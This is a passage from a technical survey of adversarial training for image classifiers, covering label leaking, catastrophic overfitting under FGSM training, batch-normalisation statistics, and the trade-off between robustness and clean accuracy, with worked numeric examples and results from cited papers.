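The four-pixel classifier from the first section had weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. The new classifier therefore has weights −1, 1, −1 and 1, with b set to zero. The table shows its results for the earlier class A image and one class B image, with a budget of 0.2.

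| Image | Clean pixels | Score when clean | Perturbed pixels | Score when perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | −0.4 (wrong) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | +0.4 (right) |
| Class B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | +0.4 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | −0.4 (right) |

The new classifier labels both perturbed images correctly and both clean ones incorrectly. It does worse than guessing on clean images because its weights have the opposite signs to the original classifier's. The perturbation pushed each image towards the wrong class, so the new classifier learned to treat the original evidence for each class as evidence for the other.

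Tao, Feng and colleagues (*Better Safe Than Sorry*, 2021) analysed noisy data of this kind. Each example has one strong feature, whose average is the label itself, and many weak features, whose average is a small number η times the label. All features have noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, so its average becomes −η times the label and slightly favours the wrong class.

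With η at 0.01 and 5,000 weak features, the best classifier for the original data classifies 89% of it correctly. The best classifier for the shifted data gives the weak features negative weights and classifies only 66% of the original data correctly. If the weak features are instead shifted towards the correct label, the classifier gives them too much weight, but its accuracy on the original data is still 86%. These percentages follow from the model's formulas, and Tao and colleagues prove the same ordering for any positive η.

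### Deep networks trained on frozen adversarial examples

Deep networks respond to frozen perturbations in much the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to publish images that nobody could use for training. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then perturbed the whole training set against it with 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They kept the correct labels and trained a new ResNet-18 on the perturbed images.

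The new network classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly. Its accuracy on clean test images was 6.25%, compared with 10% for guessing and 94.56% for training on clean images. Its accuracy on the clean originals of its training images was no better, at 6.16%. At half the budget, accuracy on clean test images was 40.14%.

Any change to the training images might lower accuracy, so Fowl and colleagues also trained a network on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. It reached 90.52% accuracy on clean images. Random changes to the images therefore account for about 4 percentage points of the lost accuracy, and the rest depends on the direction of the perturbations.

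Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had already done a kind of reverse experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They perturbed images towards a different class and labelled them as that class, so a dog that an attack had pushed towards "cat" went into the training set as a cat. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified clean images well, including those of cats.

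Fowl and colleagues repeated this with their own perturbed images, replacing each correct label with the class the original network assigned to the perturbed image. Clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, although the images were the same and the labels now looked wrong.

Both results follow if the perturbation contains real features of the class it points towards, which also occur in clean images but which people don't notice. An image of a dog perturbed towards "cat" then has the visible shape of a dog and faint features of a cat. A network trained on that image with the label "dog" learns that the faint cat features mean "dog", and it later classifies clean cats as dogs. If the label is "cat" instead, the network learns that those features mean "cat", which is also true in clean images.

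The four-pixel example works the same way. If the perturbed images swap labels, a classifier with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 fits them perfectly. It scores the clean image of class A at +0.4 and the clean image of class B at −0.4, so it classifies both correctly.

Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation by perturbing every image of a class towards the same wrong class. The new network's mistakes on clean images matched the attack. If the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network classified clean cats as dogs. They also tested whether the new network could have learned the original network's decision boundaries from the assigned labels alone. They labelled photographs of house numbers with the original network's CIFAR-10 predictions and trained a network on them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower than with the relabelled adversarial images, so the adversarial images must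 have contained useful features.

A network trained on frozen examples only has to fit those exact images. When Fowl and colleagues used adversarial training on the same images instead, clean accuracy recovered to 83.01%. Tao and colleagues' explanation amounts to applying the inequality from the first section to the ball around each perturbed copy, which contains the clean original.

### Perturbations computed against the current network

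A linear classifier can't exploit the label once the attack responds to its current weights. If training changes the weights to v, the next perturbation is −ε·y·sign(v), and the score on a perturbed image, multiplied by the label, is

$$y\,(v \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |v_i|$$

The sum is never negative, so the perturbation always counts against the true class. The classifier with weights −1, 1, −1 and 1 gave the clean image of class A a score of −0.4. A fresh FGSM step against those weights changes the pixels to 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the score falls to −1.2. The perturbation still depends on the label, but any change of weights that would exploit this dependence also changes the perturbation.

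The same holds for a linear classifier with any number of classes. Its cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the image, meaning that the loss never drops below a straight line drawn along its slope at any point. FGSM moves in a direction where that line rises, so

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\ge\; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

FGSM can therefore lower the loss only if the loss is nonlinear along the step. Because FGSM follows the upward slope at the clean image, the loss must first rise and then fall below its starting value by the end of the step.

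Suppose the network has one extra input, z, which is zero in every clean image and contributes −z + 20z³ to the score. A positive score again means class A, and the budget is 0.3. At z = 0 the score falls as z rises, so FGSM raises z for an image of class A.

| z | Score | Loss for class A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | +0.24 | 0.58 |

The attack starts in a harmful direction and overshoots. For an image of class B, FGSM moves z to −0.3, where the score is −0.24, so the network is right again. On a clean image, z is zero and contributes nothing. A network that relied only on z would classify every FGSM example correctly but could only guess on clean images.

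PGD still finds images that the network misclassifies. With small steps from the clean image, it stops near z = 0.13, where the score is about −0.09. From a random start on the far negative side, it reaches z = −0.3, where the score is −0.24. FGSM would have moved an image of class B to the same point.

FGSM training favours this kind of curve because it measures the loss only at the end of the step. The network can lower that loss by recognising the object despite the perturbation, or by changing the slope at the clean image, which controls the perturbation, so that the step ends at a point that is easy to classify. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) describes earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues that found such a solution. After one-step adversarial training, the network's decision surface curved sharply near the data points and the straight-line approximation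 behind FGSM became unreliable, so attacks computed against the network were weak and it seemed robust.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, measured this curving by computing the gradient of the loss at a clean CIFAR-10 image and at its FGSM version, then correlating the two. In the example above, the loss for class A rises with z at the clean image and falls with z at the end of the step, so the slopes have opposite signs. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on half clean and half adversarial images, the average correlation became slightly negative for budgets between about 1/255 and 3/255. Na and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for label leaking, since a longer step in the FGSM direction then lowers the loss.

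The evidence is modest because the correlation was only slightly negative, varied a good deal between images, and was averaged over 128 of them. A correlation between gradients also isn't quite the same as the slope along the FGSM direction, because FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs.

Na and colleagues also found leaking in a 110-layer ResNet trained with steps towards the least likely class and never on perturbations made with the true label. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% against FGSM at 16/255, but 9.2% against an iterative attack at only 4/255. They attribute the leaking to the similarity between FGSM and the training attack, since the loss has much the same gradient at both kinds of adversarial example. On ImageNet, the networks trained with steps towards a random or least likely class were about equally accurate on clean and FGSM images, which may be a milder case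 of the same effect. Making perturbations without the true label therefore reduces leaking but may not eliminate it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with FGSM sometimes acquire this behaviour suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy against PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. The collapse is more likely when the attack starts from the clean image instead of a random point, or when its step is too large. It also depends on the learning rate schedule and the number of epochs. Wong and colleagues measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop training when it collapses.

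Accuracy against FGSM jumps at the same moment. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one run in which this happened around the 13th epoch, on both training and test images. Because the jump also appears on test images, the network has overfitted to the attack rather than memorised particular training images.

He, Li and colleagues (2023) connect the collapse to label leaking in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only FGSM examples, starting each attack from the clean image. The collapse came at epoch 23 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and at epoch 10 with 16/255.

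| Test images | Without the collapse | With the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| FGSM | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| PGD | 41.5% | 0.1% |

He and colleagues then gave each image a random label and used that label to compute the FGSM perturbation. A network that classifies images by their content should predict the random label at most 10% of the time. After the collapse, the network trained at 16/255 predicted the random label for over 90% of the images, so the perturbation determined its answer in most cases. The network trained at 8/255 predicted the random label for about 40%.

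They also gradually increased the FGSM step size for a single image. The probability of the label used in the attack first fell, then rose again as the step approached the training budget. This real network therefore showed the same curve as the one-input example.

Much of this ability depended on one of the 64 channels in the first layer, the one whose output varied most. Removing it reduced accuracy against FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

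At 8/255, the collapse did not reduce clean accuracy, which stayed about 19 points below the 94.56% that Fowl and colleagues got from an ordinary ResNet-18 with different training settings. Low clean accuracy after the collapse is a problem especially at large budgets such as 16/255, according to He and colleagues. The budget of 0.3 used on FashionMNIST and TinyImageNet is almost five times as large as 16/255. A network can therefore read labels from perturbations and still recognise clean images about as well as before, but this seems to become harder as the budget grows.

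A remedy called GradAlign supports the view that the loss has to curve. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who introduced it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), noticed that the loss becomes much less linear around the training images when the collapse happens. GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at a clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy point in different directions. According to He and colleagues, this prevents the collapse, but aligning the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM version does not.

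Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. The paper reports perturbations that work as triggers for a class across many images. It places catastrophic overfitting in the same framework as training sets deliberately made useless, like the one Fowl and colleagues built. This account fits the idea that the network reads the label from the perturbation.

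*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers a different account, in which the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset to the concentration of the gradient in fewer pixels. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drifting weights. These accounts are compatible with label leaking, since a network that starts relying on the perturbation could well lose shared features and change its gradients.

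The collapse also depends on chance. In an experiment from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, only one of three networks trained with the same FGSM recipe but different random seeds collapsed. The adversarial-only networks that Wen and colleagues trained look like collapsed networks, but another run might have given quite different clean accuracy.

### Tests that would confirm leaking

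Testing the diagnosis would not require training new networks if Wen and colleagues kept theirs. PGD is the obvious attack to start with, but its steps need to be small. At a budget of 16/255, He and colleagues found that networks trained with PGD could also collapse when the steps were 12/255 or larger, regardless of the number of steps.

Even a score near zero against PGD would not prove label leaking, because one-step training can fail against stronger attacks without leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples targeting the least likely class, and it showed no leaking under that attack. Against an iterative attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly worse than an ordinary network's 26.4%.

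FGSM with the predicted label is a more specific test. The adversarial-only TinyImageNet network misclassifies most clean photographs, and for those the perturbation would carry the wrong label. If the network reads labels from perturbations, its accuracy should fall from 68.52% to near its clean accuracy of 18.67%. If accuracy stays high, the explanation can't be that the perturbation carries the true label. The random-label test that He and colleagues used would be even more direct, because it counts how often the network repeats a label unrelated to the picture.

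Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, trained two ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10, each with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. For one network, they guarded against label leaking by using the predicted label in FGSM instead of the true one.

| Test images | Label in training: true (apparently) | Label in training: predicted |
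|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| FGSM | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| PGD | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| FGSM from another network | 76.0% | 81.5% |

The network trained without the precaution was more accurate on images with its own FGSM perturbations than on clean images, and PGD defeated it almost completely. It had no such advantage on perturbations computed on another network, a DenseNet, which suggests that it had learned to recognise its own. Testing on perturbations from other sources would therefore also be useful. Vivek and colleagues used perturbations computed at earlier stages of the same training run and found that FGSM-trained networks were not robust to these either.

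Measuring accuracy at a range of perturbation budgets would show how the accuracy loss varies with the budget. Vivek and colleagues define label leaking as higher accuracy at larger budgets than at smaller ones. The TinyImageNet network is far more accurate at a budget of 0.3 than at zero, so its accuracy must rise somewhere in between. If leaking works as in the one-input example, accuracy should first fall below its clean level and recover only as the budget approaches the one used in training. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget, so they chose a random budget for each image. Networks trained only at 0.3 would not have had this protection.

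The sweep should include random signs as a control, with each pixel moved up or down at random by the full budget. These perturbations are the same size as FGSM perturbations but contain no information about the label. If accuracy stays low with random signs and rises only with FGSM, the network is using the label. If random signs also raise accuracy, the network depends at least partly on the size of the perturbation, and clean images would be difficult for it even if no label had leaked.

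## Normalisation statistics fitted to the wrong images

A network may come to depend on perturbed images even if their perturbations reveal no labels. Batch normalisation is one likely cause. At test time, each batch normalisation layer rescales activations using averages stored during training, and in adversarial-only training those averages all come from perturbed images. If clean images produce different activations, the layer rescales those activations wrongly.

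### How batch normalisation works

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one channel of activations. Batch normalisation handles the channels separately and turns an activation x into

$$\hat{x} = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, γ is a scale and β is a shift. Training adjusts γ and β by gradient descent, like the network's other parameters, but the layer computes μ and σ directly from the activations.

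During training, the layer computes μ and σ on the current batch and keeps a running average of each. At test time it uses the running averages, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

Suppose one channel responds to fur. Its activation is 2 without fur and 10 with fur on perturbed images, and 1 without fur and 5 with fur on clean images. If half the images show fur, the perturbed images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, and the clean images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the layer's output when γ is 1 and β is 0.

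| Image | Activation | Output with adversarial statistics | Output with clean statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, no fur | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Perturbed, fur | 10 | +1 | +3.5 |
| Clean, no fur | 1 | −1.25 | −1 |
| Clean, fur | 5 | −0.25 | +1 |

Many networks follow batch normalisation with a step that replaces negative values with zero. With the adversarial statistics, both clean images then give zero, and later layers can't distinguish the one that shows fur. The filter's outputs for the two images still differ before rescaling, so the rescaling alone causes the problem.

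Measuring μ and σ again on clean images fixes the problem. Keeping the adversarial statistics and setting γ to 2 and β to 1.5 also fixes it, because either change turns the clean activations into −1 and +1. A change in scale and shift can always cancel an error in the stored statistics, so refitting the whole layer can't show whether the statistics or the scale and shift were wrong.

### Refitting the layers on ImageNet

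Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, on ImageNet for 110 epochs. They generated the adversarial examples using 30 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. The attack was targeted, pushing each image towards a randomly chosen class, so label leaking is an unlikely cause of any drop in clean accuracy.

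Clean accuracy was 78.9% after clean-only training but 62.3% after adversarial-only training. Xie and Yuille then fine-tuned only the batch normalisation layers of the adversarially trained network, using clean images for a few epochs. This raised clean accuracy to 73%, recovering about two thirds of the drop. The convolutional filters already extracted most of the information needed to classify clean images, even though they had never been trained on any.

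Xie and Yuille also tried the reverse, taking a network trained on clean images and fine-tuning its normalisation layers on adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 0% against PGD-2000, a targeted PGD attack with 2,000 steps. The filters learned on clean images gave no robustness, even though filters learned on adversarial examples can serve for clean images.

Xie and Yuille do not report how robust the refitted network was. It probably lost most of its robustness, judging by later experiments in which networks with normalisation layers fitted to clean images had almost none.

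They also checked whether batch normalisation behaved differently in training and testing. At the end of adversarial-only training, the means in individual batches matched the running averages, but the variances did not match on some channels. Using the running averages during the last ten epochs of training raised accuracy against PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2%. Clean accuracy stayed almost unchanged, at 62.1%, so this mismatch doesn't explain why it dropped.

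Other changes recovered less clean accuracy than the refit. Training with 5 steps of PGD instead of 30 gave 67.0%. A far deeper network, ResNet-638, reached 67.2% according to the paper's results table, or 68.7% according to its text.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille were mainly interested in robustness, and the refit was a side experiment. They started from the observation that adding clean images to the training batches made networks less robust to strong attacks. They kept all the adversarial examples and varied the share of the corresponding clean images they included.

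| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Clean accuracy rises each time more clean images are added, and most of the gain comes from the first 40%. Refitting the normalisation layers raised clean accuracy almost as much as training on that share from the start. Robustness changes less regularly and is lowest at 60%. Testing with the ten-step attack would not have revealed the problem at all, because accuracy against it is slightly higher with all the clean images than with none.

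To explain the loss of robustness, Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two domains, or distributions. A batch normalisation layer that receives both estimates one mean and one variance for the mixture, which may suit neither. In the fur example, an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The two clean images then normalise to −1 and +0.14, so the fur is still detectable but its signal is weak.

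Researchers tested whether normalisation statistics cause the accuracy loss by giving the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial examples, while sharing all the filters. They also tried group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within groups of channels in a single image and stores no averages.

| Training images | Normalisation used in the test | Clean accuracy | PGD-2000 |
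|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Batch, one set | 78.9% | Not reported |
| Adversarial only | Batch, one set | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | Batch, one set | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Both | Batch, clean set | 79.3% | Not reported |
| Both | Batch, adversarial set | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

The network with two sets of normalisation layers provides the best evidence on clean accuracy. Its filters trained on clean images throughout, but with the adversarial set it classified only 64.4% of clean images correctly, about 2 points more than after adversarial-only training. Switching to the clean set added 14.9 points with the filters unchanged. On this task, then, training without clean images lowers clean accuracy mostly through the normalisation layers.

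Group normalisation with mixed training matched the robustness of adversarial-only training, and its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher. It was still 11.4 points less accurate on clean images than the clean-only network, so removing stored averages did not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. Its robustness may also be overstated. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) found that a ResNet-50 with group normalisation lost nearly all its robustness after mixed training. They attribute the difference between the two results to their untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class and is therefore harder to resist.

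Xie and Yuille acknowledge that mixed training doesn't always cause this problem. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, ordinary batch normalisation gave robust networks on ImageNet, and other groups had obtained them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler datasets leave a smaller gap between clean and adversarial images.

### Statistics or scale and shift

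Two sets of batch normalisation layers can differ in their statistics (μ and σ) and in their scale and shift (γ and β). Xie and Yuille attribute the benefit of using two sets to the statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, that used the same statistics for clean and adversarial images but a separate scale and shift for each. It was as robust as a network with completely separate batch normalisation layers, so the separate statistics were unnecessary.

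In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both parts of the question with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained on clean images and ten-step PGD examples together, and varied what they kept separate for the two kinds of image.

| Separate in training | Set used in the test | Clean, trained at 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, trained at 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
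|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Everything | Adversarial | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Everything | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% | 94.18% | 0.00% |
| Scale and shift | Adversarial | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Scale and shift | Clean | 94.74% | 0.04% | 94.30% | 0.00% |
| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
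| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

Separating only the scale and shift gave almost exactly the same results as fully separate layers, on both clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the statistics matter less than Xie and Yuille believed.

The last two rows complicate this conclusion for clean accuracy. In each row, both tests use the same filters, scale and shift, and only the statistics differ. Using adversarial statistics instead of clean ones lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points in the network trained at 8/255 and by 30.4 points in the one trained at 16/255. The wrong statistics alone can therefore greatly reduce clean accuracy, at least in a network that has learned to work with two sets.

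In adversarial-only training, however, statistics from the wrong images don't seem to cause much of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues normalised the adversarial examples with statistics measured on clean images, and updated the weights on the adversarial examples alone. If the wrong statistics caused much of the drop, this network should have done noticeably better on clean images than one from ordinary adversarial-only training, but the result was comparable.

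The difference may arise because training with two sets of statistics rewards the network for using them as a signal of which kind of image it is processing. The statistics are the only part of the network that differs between clean and adversarial images. Adversarial-only training uses a single set, so it doesn't reward this.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute that the clean and adversarial domains are far apart. Xie and Yuille had plotted the stored means and variances of 20 randomly chosen channels and found large differences between the clean and adversarial statistics. But the two sets of statistics came from separate normalisation layers, each with its own scale and shift, which alter the activations that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues measured both sets using the adversarial layers' scale and shift, the difference almost disappeared in every layer.

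This was confirmed by replacing the adversarial layers' statistics with ones measured on clean images passed through the same layers. Accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 51.75%, compared with 51.33% before. Copying the statistics from the clean layers instead reduced it to 17.1%, because the clean layers use a different scale and shift.

In a network trained only on clean images, random noise of size 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as adversarial perturbations of the same size. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, but the adversarial perturbations lowered it to zero. The size of the shift is therefore a poor predictor of how much a perturbation lowers accuracy.

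Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training involves two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and that each needs a few parameters of its own. These parameters don't have to be in normalisation layers. A network with ordinary batch normalisation but two separate sets of final layers behaved similarly, with 91.43% clean accuracy in one mode and 60.72% in the other.

Rebuffi and colleagues found the same in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together with an extra learned vector, the classification token. Their transformer had 86 million parameters and used layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from one image at a time. They added a second classification token, which has only 768 parameters. With the token trained on clean images, the transformer classified 83.56% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but had almost no robustness.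 With the other token, it classified 77.69% of clean photographs correctly, and 49.87% of photographs attacked with 40 steps of PGD.

Adversarial-only training lowered the same transformer's clean accuracy from 82.64% to 76.88%. The transformer stores no batch statistics, so statistics fitted to the wrong images can't explain the 5.76-point drop.

On this evidence, Xie and Yuille's refit may have worked mainly by changing the scale and shift. If so, it was mainly a small amount of ordinary training of a few parameters on labelled clean images, rather than a correction to the normalisation statistics. But their network was deeper than the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and its task was harder, so correcting the statistics could still have helped.

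### Choosing the layers at test time

Separate normalisation layers are hard to use in practice because the user has to choose between the clean and adversarial layers for each test image without knowing whether it has been attacked. Using the clean layers gives high accuracy on clean images and almost none on attacked ones, while using the adversarial layers substantially lowers accuracy on clean images. A detector could make the choice, but an attacker who knows about the detector would try to fool it too.

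Rebuffi and colleagues avoid choosing between the clean and robust modes by taking a weighted average of their classification tokens. Changing the weight moves the network gradually from one mode to the other. This works because the two modes share all their other parameters. When the researchers averaged two transformers trained independently, one on clean images and one on adversarial examples, both clean and robust accuracy fell immediately. Even with the averaged token, more clean accuracy means less robustness.

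Another option is to use separate normalisation layers only during training. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained networks to classify the clean and adversarial versions of each image and to give them similar internal representations. The main normalisation layers processed only the adversarial version, and an auxiliary set processed the clean one. At test time, every image went through the main layers.

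In a simplified version of the method, separating the normalisation layers raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.47% to 85.51%, and its accuracy against AutoAttack from 45.21% to 49.30%. The filters can therefore benefit from clean images that never pass through the normalisation layers used in the test. The full method reached 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% against 20 steps of PGD. When the same network used its auxiliary layers, it reached 92.84% on clean images and 1.98% against PGD. Clean accuracy was therefore about 5 points lower with the robust layers than with the auxiliary ones.

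Removing batch normalisation also avoids the choice. Rebuffi and colleagues describe a 2022 method that removed it from a standard ResNet and kept clean accuracy high under adversarial training, but made the network less robust to stronger attacks.

### LeNet and the TinyImageNet network

If Wen and colleagues used the classical LeNet, which has no batch normalisation, misfitted normalisation layers can't explain any of the drop in clean accuracy on MNIST or FashionMNIST. The large drop on FashionMNIST would then show that FGSM training can greatly reduce clean accuracy without such layers.

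The normalisation layers in ResNet-18 could have contributed to the drop on TinyImageNet. A budget of 0.3 should also move the activations further than the 16/255 that Xie and Yuille used, so the small differences that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are an unreliable guide here.

Wen and colleagues do not report a refit, but anyone with the trained network could do one in two stages. The first stage would pass clean training images through the network and measure μ and σ again, with every parameter fixed. This needs no labels, and any gain in clean accuracy would come from the statistics alone. The second stage would fine-tune γ and β on labelled clean images.

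The result would also help distinguish this explanation from label leaking. New statistics or a new scale and shift could restore much of the accuracy, as they did on ImageNet, if the filters still respond to the objects in clean photographs, but would recover little if the filters mainly detect patterns in the perturbations.

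## The cost that remains when the attack is strong

Training against PGD causes little label leaking, because an attack made of many small steps doesn't overshoot the images that fool the network. Clean accuracy still falls. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD scored 87.3% on clean test images, 7.9 points less than after clean-only training, so its error rate was 2.6 times as high.

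This network shows no sign of relying on perturbations, since it is far less accurate under attack than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues also attacked a copy trained only on clean images, then tested the PGD-trained network on the resulting images. It classified 86.0% of them correctly, almost as many as when they were clean. Something else must account for the 7.9 points of clean accuracy it lost.

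### Small networks and constant answers

One possible factor is the size of the network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in its fully connected layer, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Larger networks reached lower loss on the adversarial examples.

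The smallest MNIST networks gave the same answer for every digit, which can be a sensible solution to the min-max problem rather than a failure of training. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), and no perturbation can raise it. Suppose another network classifies most clean digits correctly, but its boundary is so close to them that an attack can lower the probability of the true class to 1%. Its loss under attack is 4.61, so the first network is better by the min-max objective, even though it is useless as a classifier.

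Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why the network needs capacity. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but a boundary that also avoids the square around each point may have to curve between the squares, which takes a more flexible network.

Limited capacity can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, however, because the network that Raghunathan and colleagues examined fitted every training image and still did worse on new ones.

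### A task on which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* offers a more pessimistic explanation, which is that some tasks force any robust classifier to be less accurate. The paper proves this for an artificial task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

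The strong feature agrees with the label with probability p. Each weak feature equals η times the label plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.4 and there are 100 weak features. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 66% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 100 matches it 99.997% of the time. The average has a mean of 0.4 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, so noise would have to move it by four standard deviations to change its sign.

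An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.8 can shift the weak features against the label, moving their mean from 0.4 to −0.4. The averaging classifier is then almost always wrong. The strong feature remains useful because a value of +1 falls only to +0.2 and keeps its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at a budget of 0.2 | Accuracy at a budget of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.997% | 97.7% | 0.003% |
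| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The robust choice at a budget of 0.8 gives up 5 points of clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.2, the averaging classifier does better even under attack, so there is no reason to give up those points. The two are equally accurate under attack at a budget of about 0.24.

A cleverer combination of features can't escape the trade-off at the larger budget. The paper's theorem covers every possible classifier, provided that p is below 1 and the attacker's budget is at least 2η. If the classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

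$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

When the attack reverses the weak features of a class A example whose strong feature is correct, the result is indistinguishable from a clean class B example whose strong feature is incorrect. Only 5% of clean examples have an incorrect strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies 1% of clean examples, so it misclassifies at most a fifth of that 5% and classifies the rest by their weak features. Under attack, 95% of all examples look like those with an incorrect strong feature, and their weak features indicate the wrong class. The classifier can therefore be right about at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of the total.

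A second theorem describes what a linear classifier (a support vector machine) learns when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, which the numbers above just satisfy. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% adversarial accuracy at a budget of 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of p on both clean and adversarial inputs, for any budget below 1. Both results assume that training has access to the whole distribution, so more data wouldn't prevent the drop in clean accuracy. The drop also doesn't involve leaked labels or normalisation layers.

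The paper also compares linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. An ordinary classifier restricted to the well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training, and adding more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. The artificial task showed the same pattern, although a linear classifier of digits is much simpler than a ResNet trained on photographs.

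Deep networks provide a weaker hint. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note that robust networks typically assign a probability of 60% to 70% to their correct answers on CIFAR-10 test images, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. Discarding a lot of weak evidence would make a network less certain, but so could other effects of adversarial training.

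### Whether real classes are far enough apart

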